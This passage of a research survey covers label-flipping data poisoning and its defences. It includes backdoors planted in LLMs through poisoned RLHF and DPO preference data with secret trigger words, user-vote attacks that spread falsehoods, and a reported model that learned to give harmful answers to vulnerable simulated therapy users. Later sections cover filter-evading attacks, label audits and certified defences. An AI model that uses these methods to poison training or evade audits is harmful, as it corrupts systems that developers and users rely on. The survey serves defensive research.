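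Knowing the victim model therefore gives the attacker an eight- to tenfold advantage with a trigger and a twofold advantage without one. It is uncertain whether the attacker could use a substitute model to choose the pairs instead. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential 0.5 per cent of pairs across models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent of these pairs, far more than expected by chance, while Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. But the researchers did not train one model on pairs chosen with another, and different sets of pairs may work equally well.

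Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that the attacker's knowledge helped much less against RLHF. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts ending in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. When the attacker contaminated 0.5 per cent of the data, chosen at random, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word fell from 73.3 to 42.5 per cent. When the attacker instead used a clean reward model to pick the most harmful conversations, accuracy fell only to 49.1 per cent. Picking conversations this way worked better than random choice at 3 per cent of the data and equally well at 5 per cent.

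The reward model was easier to corrupt than the finished language model, which responded reliably to the secret word only when about 5 per cent of the data were contaminated, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages weaken a carefully chosen attack that works against DPO. Rando and Tramèr probably made the attack easier by reusing the same prompts in both stages, which a developer need not do. *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of attackers who insert new pairs, supports this with its finding that using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakens the attack.

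A recent result also shows that models can learn false preferences and still not act on them most of the time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two small models with DPO on data in which 10 per cent of the pairs were contaminated to make the models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. Both models came to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the contaminated pairs. But when they wrote their own answers, the attack succeeded only 30 per cent of the time for one and 7 per cent for the other. This attacker supplied answers as well as labels, so flipping labels alone would probably have worked no better.

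### A share of the labels or a fixed number?

These percentages matter less if a fixed number of false examples is enough, because an attacker can supply a few hundred examples to a data set of any size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this in pre-training, the first stage of learning from text. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

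The evidence on preference data suggests that the number of contaminated examples an attacker needs grows with the size of the data set, at least for broad goals. According to Yang and colleagues, the theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) implies that an attacker who adds pairs must add a number proportional to the size of the original data set. Rando and Tramèr likewise concluded that the share of contaminated data mattered more than the number of contaminated prompts used in training. One likely reason is that every honest comparison of a safe and a dangerous answer works against an attacker who wants harmful answers in general, whereas nothing in the clean data contradicts a backdoor, because its trigger appears in no honest document. None of these studies tested this directly by varying the amount of clean preference data while holding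 the number of flipped labels fixed.

### Hiding among honest disagreements

People often disagree about which answer is better. After training on clean labels, Rando and Tramèr's reward model matched the human choice on only 73 per cent of new pairs, which they regard as a strong result. This much disagreement makes a few per cent of false labels hard to spot.

Filters that discard suspicious pairs have had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues removed the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest training loss, the share of lengthened answers fell from 73.1 to 65.3 per cent, but harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 12.0 per cent, presumably because the filter also removed useful honest labels. None of the three defences that Wu and colleagues tried on LLaMA-7B had much effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) bases its defence on the fixed gradient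 shift described above. The developer calculates in advance how much damage each label could do if someone had flipped it, then removes or down-weights the most dangerous pairs. The developer doesn't need to guess the attacker's method, but the defence also removes or down-weights some honest labels.

Checking labels does not detect attacks that leave every label correct. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes one such attack on models that answer questions about images, in which the attacker makes imperceptible changes to the pictures.

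### Votes from users

Preferences come from users as well as paid annotators. *Constraining Participation* (2024) notes that OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's users, together with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to state falsehoods. Anyone with an account could therefore contribute a label to at least one deployed system.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines what such a user could do with only prompts and votes. The attacker cannot write the answers, so they prompt the model until it produces the desired falsehood, then vote for that answer and against the usual ones. The researchers mixed these votes with honest feedback and trained the model on both, using a method related to DPO that takes single votes instead of pairs. The falsehood then appeared in other users' conversations. The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture or data,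 but success still depends on how many honest votes the company collects and which ones it keeps.

User feedback can distort a model even without an attacker. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful answers, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

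### From small open models to deployed ones

None of these studies attacked a deployed chatbot. Most used open models with at most 13 billion parameters and one public data set at a time, and the two main RLHF studies included no screening of annotators. The results show that false preferences can change a model's behaviour and that simple rules are often good at choosing them, but the studies did not measure what percentage an attacker would need against a company that filters its data, mixes many sources and trains in several rounds.

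*PoisonBench* (2024) measures attacks that alter the preferred answers, and found across 22 models that larger ones were not always more resistant, so size alone is a poor reason to expect safety. Mixing data from several sources should help more. Wu and colleagues point out that about 330,000 pairs in the public collection their experiment drew on came from only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could contaminate nearly 6 per cent of it. If that collection made up a tenth of a company's preference data, their share would drop to about 0.6 per cent, well below what a general attack on safety needed but above the 0.3 per cent that promoted a single answer in a repetitive data set. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, limiting how much each one labels, and taking a majority vote on every pair.

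Some developers have another language model judge the pairs instead. Crowd workers then have no labels to flip, so an attacker would have to mislead the judge, much as Bi-Iocane misled antivirus engines. If the judge is an open model, the attacker can test answers on a private copy first.

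## Does keeping the model or its defence secret protect it?

A developer can keep secret which model it trains and how it screens its labels. Hiding the model gives little protection against an attacker who has the training data, because label flips computed on a substitute model often harm an unknown victim too. Hiding the defence could help more, because most of the attacks described so far assume that the victim trains on every label it receives, and they may fail if it corrects or discards some. A defence-aware attacker knows the defence and plans around it, so the value of keeping the defence secret is how much more damage this attacker does than an unaware one.

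### An SVM that expects false labels

The noise-robust SVM that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2011 assumes that each training label has the same probability μ of being false, independently of the others. An SVM finds its weights α_i by minimising

½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j K_ij − Σ_i α_i

where K_ij is the kernel's value for examples i and j. The labels appear only as products of pairs. Flipping one label of a pair reverses the sign of y_i y_j, and flipping both leaves it unchanged. Averaged over all possible flips, the product for two different examples shrinks by the factor

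(1 − 2μ)² = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ)

which is 0.64 when μ is 0.1 and zero when μ is 0.5. The terms with i = j do not shrink, because a label multiplied by itself is always 1. The noise-robust SVM therefore multiplies the off-diagonal kernel entries by this factor, leaves the diagonal alone and trains as usual.

After this change, the diagonal terms α_i² K_ii count for more. Because the weights are squared, one large weight is penalised more than several small ones with the same total. Training therefore spreads the influence over more examples, and a few false labels move the boundary less. The correction helped mainly when C was high, which makes sense because a low C already keeps every weight small.

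A deliberate attacker does not flip labels independently and with equal probability. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA, their attack that repeatedly retrains the victim, to the noise-robust SVM. They found that this SVM resisted random flips but "still greatly suffers from ALFA". They describe the test in only two sentences, so it is hard to tell how much protection remained. The adaptation was probably easy, since an attacker who already retrains an SVM only has to swap one kernel matrix for another.

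The correction can also fail against attackers who don't take it into account. Bal and colleagues tested it on pictures of handwritten ones and sevens and matched its noise setting to the true share of false labels, which a real developer would not know. With 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the noise-robust SVM was 94.0 per cent accurate after training, compared with 92.0 per cent for an ordinary SVM. With 25 per cent flipped, it was less accurate than the ordinary SVM, at 71.2 against 74.1 per cent.

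### Relabelling examples that disagree with their neighbours

Another approach is to correct the labels before training. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, reasoned that damaging flips tend to lie far from the boundary, where most nearby examples have the opposite label. Their method finds each training example's k nearest neighbours and gives the example their most common label if at least a fraction η of them have it.

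To test this, they simulated an attacker who flips one label at a time, retraining a linear classifier for every remaining candidate and keeping the most damaging flip. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier but assumed there would be no relabelling. Flipping 20 of 100 training labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on a breast cancer data set, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its clean level on all three, though it was slightly higher when there was no attack.

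These experiments set η to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label among a point's neighbours always has a share of at least one half, so the method replaced every label with the majority label of its neighbours. In effect, the linear classifier learned from the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier. An attacker who knows this can concentrate false labels so that they form the majority in a neighbourhood. Suppose eleven spam messages are so alike that each one's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten. If the attacker marks four as legitimate, the method corrects all four. If the attacker marks seven, each of those has six falsely labelled neighbours and keeps its false label. The other four each have seven, so the method relabels them as legitimate too, and all eleven labels end up false.

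Paudice and colleagues left for future work attackers who try to avoid detection or whose label flips support each other. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) presents a label-flipping attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers, with a proven guarantee on how close it comes to the best possible attack. It does not target relabelling, but the classifiers it attacks use the same voting rule as relabelling does.

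Relabelling also had mixed results in Bal and colleagues' experiments, where no attack targeted it. On the ones and sevens with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, it raised an SVM's final accuracy from 92.0 to 97.7 per cent. On film reviews with 40 per cent flipped, it lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 70.6 per cent, presumably because false labels outnumbered true ones in parts of the data. A developer who cannot estimate the number of false labels would not know which result to expect. Paudice and colleagues deal with this by choosing k on a small set of trusted labels that the attacker cannot change.

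### Attacks built to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, compared attackers who ignore a defence with attackers who plan for it. Their victims remove the most unusual training examples before training a linear classifier. They tested five ways to measure how unusual an example is:

- its distance from the average of its class
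- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- its loss under a model trained on all the data
- how much of it lies outside the main directions in which the data vary
- its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but their own attacks did. By adding 3 per cent more examples to the training set, they raised an SVM's error from 3 to 24 per cent on a set of spam e-mails and from 12 to 29 per cent on film reviews.

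The attacks use two main ideas. The first is to put the false examples close together, so that each has near neighbours and passes the fifth filter. Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker using only two distinct points, each copied many times, can do as much damage to an SVM as with more varied examples. The second idea is to treat the filters as constraints in the attacker's optimisation, so that every solution passes them. One of the attacks starts by finding "decoy" parameters, which give a high error on test data but a low loss on the training data. It then looks for examples that would make the victim learn the decoy parameters. These examples have a low loss once the victim has trained on them, so a filter that removes high-loss examples does not catch them.

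They also warn against relying on strong regularisation. It limits the influence of each example, but can make the model more vulnerable by leaving it less able to fit the false examples. With the hinge loss, false examples that the model never fits continue to influence the decision boundary.

This attacker can do more than a label attacker, who has to find existing examples that would pass the filters with the wrong label, and there may not be enough of them. But the fourth and fifth filters score only the inputs, so flipping a label does not change an example's score.

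### Auditing labels with features that never saw them

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, by Dey and Islam, tests defences against FLIP, the attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. In most of the experiments, the attacker flips 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10. The defender deletes suspicious examples before training, using only the images and labels, with no trusted examples and no sign that an attack has happened.

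An audit of this kind needs a set of features, a test that scores each label, and a rule for how many examples to delete. Dey and Islam first kept the test the same and changed only the features. Their neighbour test calculates the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. These are the results when the attacker wants dogs classified as cats:

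| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Victim network trained on the contaminated labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Victim's architecture trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

Many earlier defences use the features in the first row. A network trained on false labels changes its features until the labels fit, so dogs labelled "cat" end up close to the cats and the test does not detect them. The third row is a control, since anyone with clean labels would not need an audit. It shows that a network trained on labels can provide excellent features for the test, as long as those labels are not the ones being audited.

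Dey and Islam's best audit on unaltered FLIP attacks uses DINOv2 features and a different test. It averages the features of each class, leaves out the 20 per cent of images farthest from the average, and averages again. An image is suspicious if it resembles another class's average more than its own. They compared this prototype audit with SPECTRE, a defence that searches the victim's own features for unusual groups and that FLIP's inventors had found effective. All rates are in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

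| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 99.7 | 89.5 |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0 | 90.9 |
| Trucks as deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 0.2 | 92.2 |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 94.7 | 89.3 |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 51.3 | 89.1 |
| Dogs as cats | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 24.3 | 91.9 |

The prototype audit gave better results by deleting about 6 per cent of the data than SPECTRE did by deleting 20 per cent. The version of SPECTRE used in this comparison came close to the published results on trucks, so the audit was not compared with a weak copy. The audit is also faster. Computing the DINOv2 features took about 8 per cent as long as training the victim once, while SPECTRE requires a full training run before it can start.

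The advantage applies only to tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups without using individual labels, and it relies on structure that the contaminated network creates as it learns the attack. When dogs were labelled as cats, its AUROC within the target class fell from 0.903 on the victim's features to 0.122 on DINOv2's. DINOv2 also suits CIFAR-10 unusually well, and a nearest-neighbour classifier on its features classifies 96.3 per cent of the images correctly. The features available for an audit of medical scans or satellite pictures might be much less useful.

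### Why the best detector may not give the safest model

Researchers usually rank audits by how well they detect false labels. Dey and Islam instead retrained the victim after each audit, letting every audit delete the same number of images. For dogs as cats, they obtained these results:

| Test, using DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success after retraining (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 56.9 |
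| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6 |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3 |
| Prototype, trimmed averages | 0.951 | 25.7 |
| Prototype, ordinary averages | 0.951 | 23.0 |

The two tests with the lowest AUROC gave by far the safest models. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the trimmed prototype test but left 2.6 times as much of the attack. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 labels, but an audit deletes only the few thousand ranked most suspicious, so a test can rank most labels well and still put too many correct labels in the group to be deleted.

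Dey and Islam also point to reversals within each family, such as 56.9 against 53.6 per cent for the two neighbour tests. These are weaker evidence because they could come from variation between training runs, which gave the success rate after a prototype audit a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The gap between Confident Learning and the prototype tests is far too large to be explained by that variation.

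### When the attacker knows the audit

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's features, test, threshold and code. This attacker starts from FLIP's ranking of the most useful label flips, discards any that the audit would score above a chosen limit, and uses the highest-ranked of the rest. Flipping the labels of several neighbouring images makes each one look less suspicious, so the attacker repeats the selection three times with the updated labels.

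When the attacker labelled dogs as cats, the prototype audit detected only 1.4 per cent of the flips chosen to evade it. The neighbour audit, which had looked worse against unaware attackers, detected 58.5 per cent of the same flips. This comparison somewhat favours the neighbour audit, because the attacker had not tried to evade it. Better evidence is that, with the same limit on suspicion, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the prototype audit but only 5 that passed the neighbour audit. The neighbour audit's score can take just 21 values, so it ranks images crudely but also gives the attacker few small improvements to exploit.

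Switching to an audit the attacker did not expect made little difference to the retrained model. These are the attack success rates when each audit deleted 5 per cent of the data, again averaged over three runs:

| Audit the attacker tried to evade | Same audit used (per cent) | Other audit used (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 13.8 | 15.8 |
| Prototype | 24.2 | 22.2 |

In the second row, the unexpected audit caught 45.0 per cent of the flips and the expected audit caught 28.4 per cent, but the success rates differed by only 2 points. Three runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real. A developer would have gained almost nothing by keeping secret which of the two audits it used.

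The success rates in the same table are less alarming than the detection rates. After the prototype audit, the unaware attacker's success rate was 24.3 per cent and the aware attacker's was 24.2. The amounts of deleted data differ slightly, but the attacker clearly gained little from knowing the audit, because the flips that pass it are less useful for planting a backdoor. Even without any deletion, the aware attacker's success rate would have been only 4 to 5 points higher, far below the 94.7 per cent of unrestricted FLIP. A known audit can therefore protect a model by forcing the attacker to use weaker flips, even if it detects few of them.

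The number of suitable images available to the attacker depends on the classes. Dey and Islam found 265 dogs with at least half of their neighbours labelled "cat", but no trucks with at least half labelled "deer". When the attacker had to choose trucks with at least a tenth of their neighbours labelled "deer", the attack's success rate fell from 99.9 to 1.7 per cent. For this pair, the defence did not need to be secret. Of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 28 others also had no images that met the one-half threshold, but Dey and Islam did not train victim models on those pairs.

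A stronger attacker might do better, because the one in these experiments chose which images to mislabel but kept the false labels FLIP had already assigned, and did not recompute FLIP to account for the audit. Dey and Islam therefore do not claim that their audit withstands defence-aware attackers in general.

### Practising on false labels

Adversarial training does not require finding the false labels first. In FLORAL, a version by Bal and colleagues, a simulated attacker flips the labels of examples with large weights α_i, and after each round the SVM adjusts its own weights slightly to fit the altered labels. They give this attacker full access to the model because they consider relying on secrecy poor practice.

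On an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents with clean labels, FLORAL was 96.6 per cent accurate and an ordinary SVM was 96.8 per cent accurate. After alfa-tilt, the attack that turns the boundary as far as possible, had flipped 25 per cent of the labels, FLORAL's final accuracy was 82.4 per cent and the ordinary SVM's was 72.2 per cent. FLORAL also restored between 25 and 35 per cent of the false labels during training.

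On film reviews with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, FLORAL was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary SVM. The language model RoBERTa reached 77.2 per cent accuracy on its own, 85.8 per cent with an ordinary SVM as its final layer, and 86.4 per cent with FLORAL as that layer, so most of the improvement came from using an SVM at all.

The attacks in these tests were also not tailored to the defence, even though the simulated attacker had full access. Bal and colleagues chose the contaminated labels before training and used the same labels to compare all the defences. An attacker who knew about their defence, FLORAL, could run its whole training procedure on many sets of label flips and choose the set that did the most damage. They acknowledge that FLORAL may be less effective against other attacks.

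*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) extends the idea to graphs, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each paper partly from the features of the papers linked to it, so one false label can affect many predictions. Its method, CoLAT, trains a second network to give linked papers similar features if their labels agree and different features if they do not. CoLAT selects the papers that fit worst with their neighbours, gives each one the label that most increases the classifier's loss, trains the classifier on the result, and repeats.

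On a graph of 2,810 papers, a published attack that flipped 20 per cent of the labels left an ordinary graph network with 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.9 per cent for CoLAT. Using the second network only once, to correct suspicious labels before training, improved accuracy by about 1 point instead of 13. The gains were smaller on a graph whose linked items often belong to different classes, and under one of the attacks CoLAT was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

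One of their examples shows again that counting false labels is a poor way to judge a defence. CoLAT restored 10 of 28 contaminated labels but flipped 13 correct ones, leaving 31 false labels. Accuracy still rose by 12 points. The attacker had chosen the original 28 for their combined harm, and CoLAT broke up that combination. Like FLORAL, CoLAT was tested only against attacks that didn't take it into account. An attacker who knew about it could look for papers whose links already point mostly to the wrong class.

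### How long a secret lasts

The strongest evidence that secrecy helps comes from Koh and colleagues, whose filters stopped every attack designed without accounting for them. But the study also produced attacks that can pass a broad range of filters at once, so an attacker may only need to guess that the developer uses a common one. Attackers can also read about defences in published papers, and many people in a large company will know which one it chose.

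The developer of a label-trained system has one advantage in timing, because the attacker has to submit false labels before training starts and the developer can choose how to audit them after receiving them. If the developer collects the data set only once, the defence has to stay secret only until the last label arrives. The developer could even use an audit method that did not exist when the attacker supplied the labels.

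This advantage is much smaller for a system that regularly retrains on new labels, such as a spam filter. After each update, a spammer can send test messages to see whether the false reports had any effect. If not, the spammer can vary the timing, the accounts or the choice of messages and try again. Secrecy then delays the attacker by some number of updates, which none of these studies measured.

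A small set of trusted labels, like the one Paudice and colleagues use, is easier to protect than the design of a defence. The attacker can know that the set exists and how the developer uses it, as long as he cannot change it. If its contents leak, the developer can replace a few hundred labels far more easily than a whole training set or screening system.

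## What can be guaranteed whatever the attacker knows?

The defences in the previous section come without proofs, so an attacker might still find a set of label flips that defeats them. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction on a particular input would stay the same after any change of up to r training labels. Knowing the victim's algorithm, settings and data only helps an attacker choose which labels to change, so it doesn't help against a certified prediction if the attacker can change at most r labels. The defender still has to guess how many labels the attacker can change.

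Developers often have to calculate a certificate from labels that an attacker may already have contaminated, but it can still show that the attack did not change a prediction. Suppose it shows that the prediction stays the same for every set of labels within r changes of the developer's own. If the attacker changed no more than r labels, the clean labels are one of those sets, so the model gives the prediction it would have given without the attack. That prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate covers only whether label flips can change it.

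### One flip, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain certificates by splitting the training set into k parts, training a separate model on the labels in each part, and having the k models vote on every new input. Each label is in only one part, so flipping it can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single flip can switch that model's vote to any class the attacker wants.

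Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. A flip can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 240 by 2. After 120 flips, the vote could be tied at 500 each. A fixed order of the classes breaks ties, so the prediction survives any 120 flips if that order favours the leader, and any 119 if it favours the runner-up. In general, the number of flips is

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

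where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, and t is 1 if ties favour the runner-up and 0 if they don't.

The proof requires that the split not depend on the labels, because otherwise a flip could move an example from one part to another and affect two models. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images by their pixel values and assign them to the parts in turn. Training must also be deterministic, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random seeds, so that a model's vote can't change unless its part of the data does. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the split, the seeds and all the models.

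With 1,000 parts, each model gets only 50 CIFAR-10 labels, very few for learning to recognise ten kinds of object. But a label attacker doesn't change the images, so all the models can learn from all 50,000 images without their labels. Levine and Feizi first train a network to extract features from the unlabelled images, then fit a linear classifier to the labels in each part. The last column of the table gives the number of label flips at which half of all test images still have a correct and certified prediction.

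| Models | Labels per model | Accuracy of one model (per cent) | Accuracy of the vote (per cent) | Flips certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.06 | 90.89 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.25 | 90.33 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.83 | 89.02 | 392 |

Splitting the data more finely makes the individual models much worse but hardly affects the vote. It also raises the maximum number of flips that can be certified, because even a unanimous vote of k models can withstand at most k/2 flips. The vote of 50 models reaches that limit.

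The best result, 392 flips, is less than 0.8 per cent of the labels. A certificate can cover an input that contains a backdoor's trigger, since the models vote on it like any other input. But a vote of 1,000 models can't certify a prediction against more than 500 flips, so it gives no guarantee against FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, at its usual strength of 1,500 flips.

The guarantee can be far larger on an easier task. A version of the method specialised for telling handwritten ones from sevens classified 95.5 per cent of test images correctly, and all of those predictions were guaranteed to stay correct if an attacker flipped any 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels. This is presumably possible because the images fall into two groups by shape, so the labels only have to show which digit each group is. The guarantee is also close to the largest any method could give, because if an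 attacker flipped half the labels in each group, the labels would no longer show this.

### Hiding the attack in noise

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method in which the defender adds noise to the labels. In principle, the defender trains a huge number of classifiers, each on a copy of the data with every label flipped at random with probability q, and takes their most common answer. A few deliberate flips hardly change the mixture of noisy copies, so they can't change the vote by much.

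In a simple version of the calculation for two classes, flipping one label makes any given noisy copy of the data at most (1 − q)/q times as likely as before. With q = 0.4, this factor is 1.5. If 1 per cent of the noisy classifiers disagree with the consensus, nine flips can raise that share to at most 0.01 × 1.5⁹, or about 38 per cent, so the prediction stays the same whichever nine labels the attacker flips. Ten flips might raise the share to 58 per cent, which would change the prediction. Tighter versions of the calculation guarantee it against more flips. More noise also brings the factor closer to 1, but it makes the classifiers less accurate.

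Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using linear ones, for which they can calculate the consensus directly. Levine and Feizi report that this method certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips. They also report that on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, it was less than 60 per cent accurate even without an attack. Their own method, a vote of 3,000 models, was 93.9 per cent accurate on MNIST and certified half the test images against 645 flips.

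### Full knowledge in the defender's hands

Partition aggregation ignores how the voting models work and assumes the worst case, that a single false label can change a model's vote. This can be much too pessimistic, because a model trained on 5,000 labels will seldom change its vote when one is false. Defenders have full knowledge of their own models, so they can calculate how many labels would have to be flipped to change each vote.

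Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, showed how to do this for very wide neural networks. Their method, LabelCert, depends on a mathematical equivalence. As the layers of a network become infinitely wide, training it with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights gives the same predictions as training an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel compares two inputs by how similarly the network's output for each would respond to small changes in the parameters. The score of a new input t is then

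Σ α_i y_i Q_ti

where Q_ti is the kernel's value for t and training example i. To certify the prediction, the defender looks for the flips that push this score furthest towards the other class. That is the attacker's bilevel problem again, with a single input as the target. LabelCert replaces the inner training step with the equations that a trained SVM must satisfy, and a solver can then find the true worst case among all possible flips. The earlier attacks on SVMs could only approximate it.

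The result is exact, so if LabelCert can't certify a prediction against r flips, some set of r or fewer flips changes it. When a vote fails to certify a prediction, such a set may not exist. Sabanayagam and colleagues also certify all the test predictions together, which accounts for the attacker having to use the same flips for every input, whereas separate certificates allow for a different worst case each time. But the problem is NP-hard in general, and the method is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

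Mohgaonkar and colleagues, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for large data sets by using very strong regularisation. If the absolute kernel values between each training example and all the training examples add up to at most 1/C, every weight α_i equals C whatever the labels are. This is because raising any weight then never worsens the SVM's training objective, so training pushes all the weights to their maximum. The flips no longer affect one another, so the defender can find the smallest damaging set by ranking them, as for least squares.

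In the six-point example from the second section, the numerator of w is 12. Flipping the label of 3 or −3 lowers it to 6, and flipping both lowers it to zero, so the classifier is safe from any single flip but not from every pair.

With this method, called ScaLabelCert, a single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at about 1,000 flips, twice the limit for a vote of 1,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combine the calculation with voting in EnsembleCert. Suppose ten models vote eight to two and ties favour the leader. The attacker has to change four votes, so the usual rule certifies three flips. If the defender can prove that changing each of the eight models' votes takes at least 20 flips, the attacker needs at least 80, and the prediction is safe from any 79. In practice some votes take fewer flips to change than others, and moving a vote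 to a third class may take fewer than moving it to the runner-up. EnsembleCert finds the combination that needs the fewest flips by solving a version of the knapsack problem, in time that grows with the square of the number of models.

On CIFAR-10, ten models trained with a regression loss withstood a median of 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. The paper reports this as a 26.5 per cent gain. The gap was wider on MNIST, where 12 models withstood 356 flips and 1,200 withstood 82.

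These figures weaken the case for splitting the data as finely as possible, but they aren't the highest reported. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models withstood 392 flips on CIFAR-10, by a stricter measure that counts all test images instead of only the correctly classified ones. The advantage of using few parts also depends on strong regularisation. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues regularised the models weakly, splitting the data more finely improved the guarantee. With very many parts, the new certificates were no better than the old ones, because a model with only a few labels often does change its vote after one flip.

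A single strongly regularised model can do better than a voting ensemble. On the ones and sevens, a model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80 per cent at a number of label flips where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero. Splitting the data makes the proof easier but can also reduce robustness.

### Where the certificates stop

All these guarantees against label flips assume that the attacker hasn't tampered with the inputs. Without this assumption, Levine and Feizi's models could no longer learn from images in the other parts of the training set. A vote of 50 models on CIFAR-10 was then 70.16 per cent accurate and, for the median test image, withstood the insertion or deletion of nine training examples. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.52 per cent, so no certificate could cover half the test images. This weaker guarantee is the one that applies to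 the attacks on malware detectors and to spammers who vote on their own messages, since these attackers add new examples.

Certificates for wide networks are only approximate for real networks, which have finite width, unless the defender accounts for the difference between the network's output and the SVM's. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, this difference is, with high probability, at most a constant times ln w/√w, which shrinks slowly as w grows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried another method that works directly on finite networks, but its guarantees are looser. The very strong regularisation behind the fast calculation can also reduce accuracy on clean data, though they describe the loss as acceptable.

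Voting works poorly when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers in seven classes. A graph network trained without splitting was 78.77 per cent accurate, but the vote with 80 parts was only about 40 per cent accurate. With 281 parts, each model would have had an average of four labels, fewer than the number of classes, and the certificate still couldn't have covered more than 140 label flips.

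They solve this by letting each model label more papers itself. The model first spreads the labels in its part along the links between papers, then trains a network and adds the network's most confident predictions as labels. Each model uses only its own part's labels, so a flipped label can still affect only one vote. Gosch and colleagues report much stronger guarantees as a result, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

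### Errors that no learner can avoid

Learning theory guarantees that, on some problems, an adversary can force errors on every learner without knowing which one the victim uses.

Suppose that a quarter of all mail is identical copies of one newsletter, and a filter has to learn from its training data whether the newsletter is spam. An adversary controls 20 per cent of the training examples and makes them all copies of the newsletter with the wrong label. The other 80 per cent are honest, and a quarter of those, also 20 per cent of the total, are copies with the right label. The training data therefore contain equal numbers of newsletters marked as spam and as legitimate, and the mixture would be the same if the other label were right. Whichever label the filter learns, it will misclassify 25 per cent of all mail if the other is correct, and more data won't help.

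If the adversary controls a share η of the examples and the newsletter makes up a share ε of the mail, the true and false labels balance when (1 − η)ε = η. The forced error is therefore

ε = η/(1 − η)

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved this limit for nearly any set of rules a learner might choose between. Their proof uses four inputs and counts errors separately for each class, but it makes two possible truths indistinguishable in the same way. They state the result as a limit on the noise rate, which can be at most ε/(1 + ε) if the learner wants an error below ε. For 90 per cent accuracy, fewer than about one example in eleven can be false.

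This limit applies to malicious noise, where chance determines which examples the adversary gets, and the adversary can replace both the input and the label. It doesn't describe label contamination, since the adversary in the example had to send extra newsletters.

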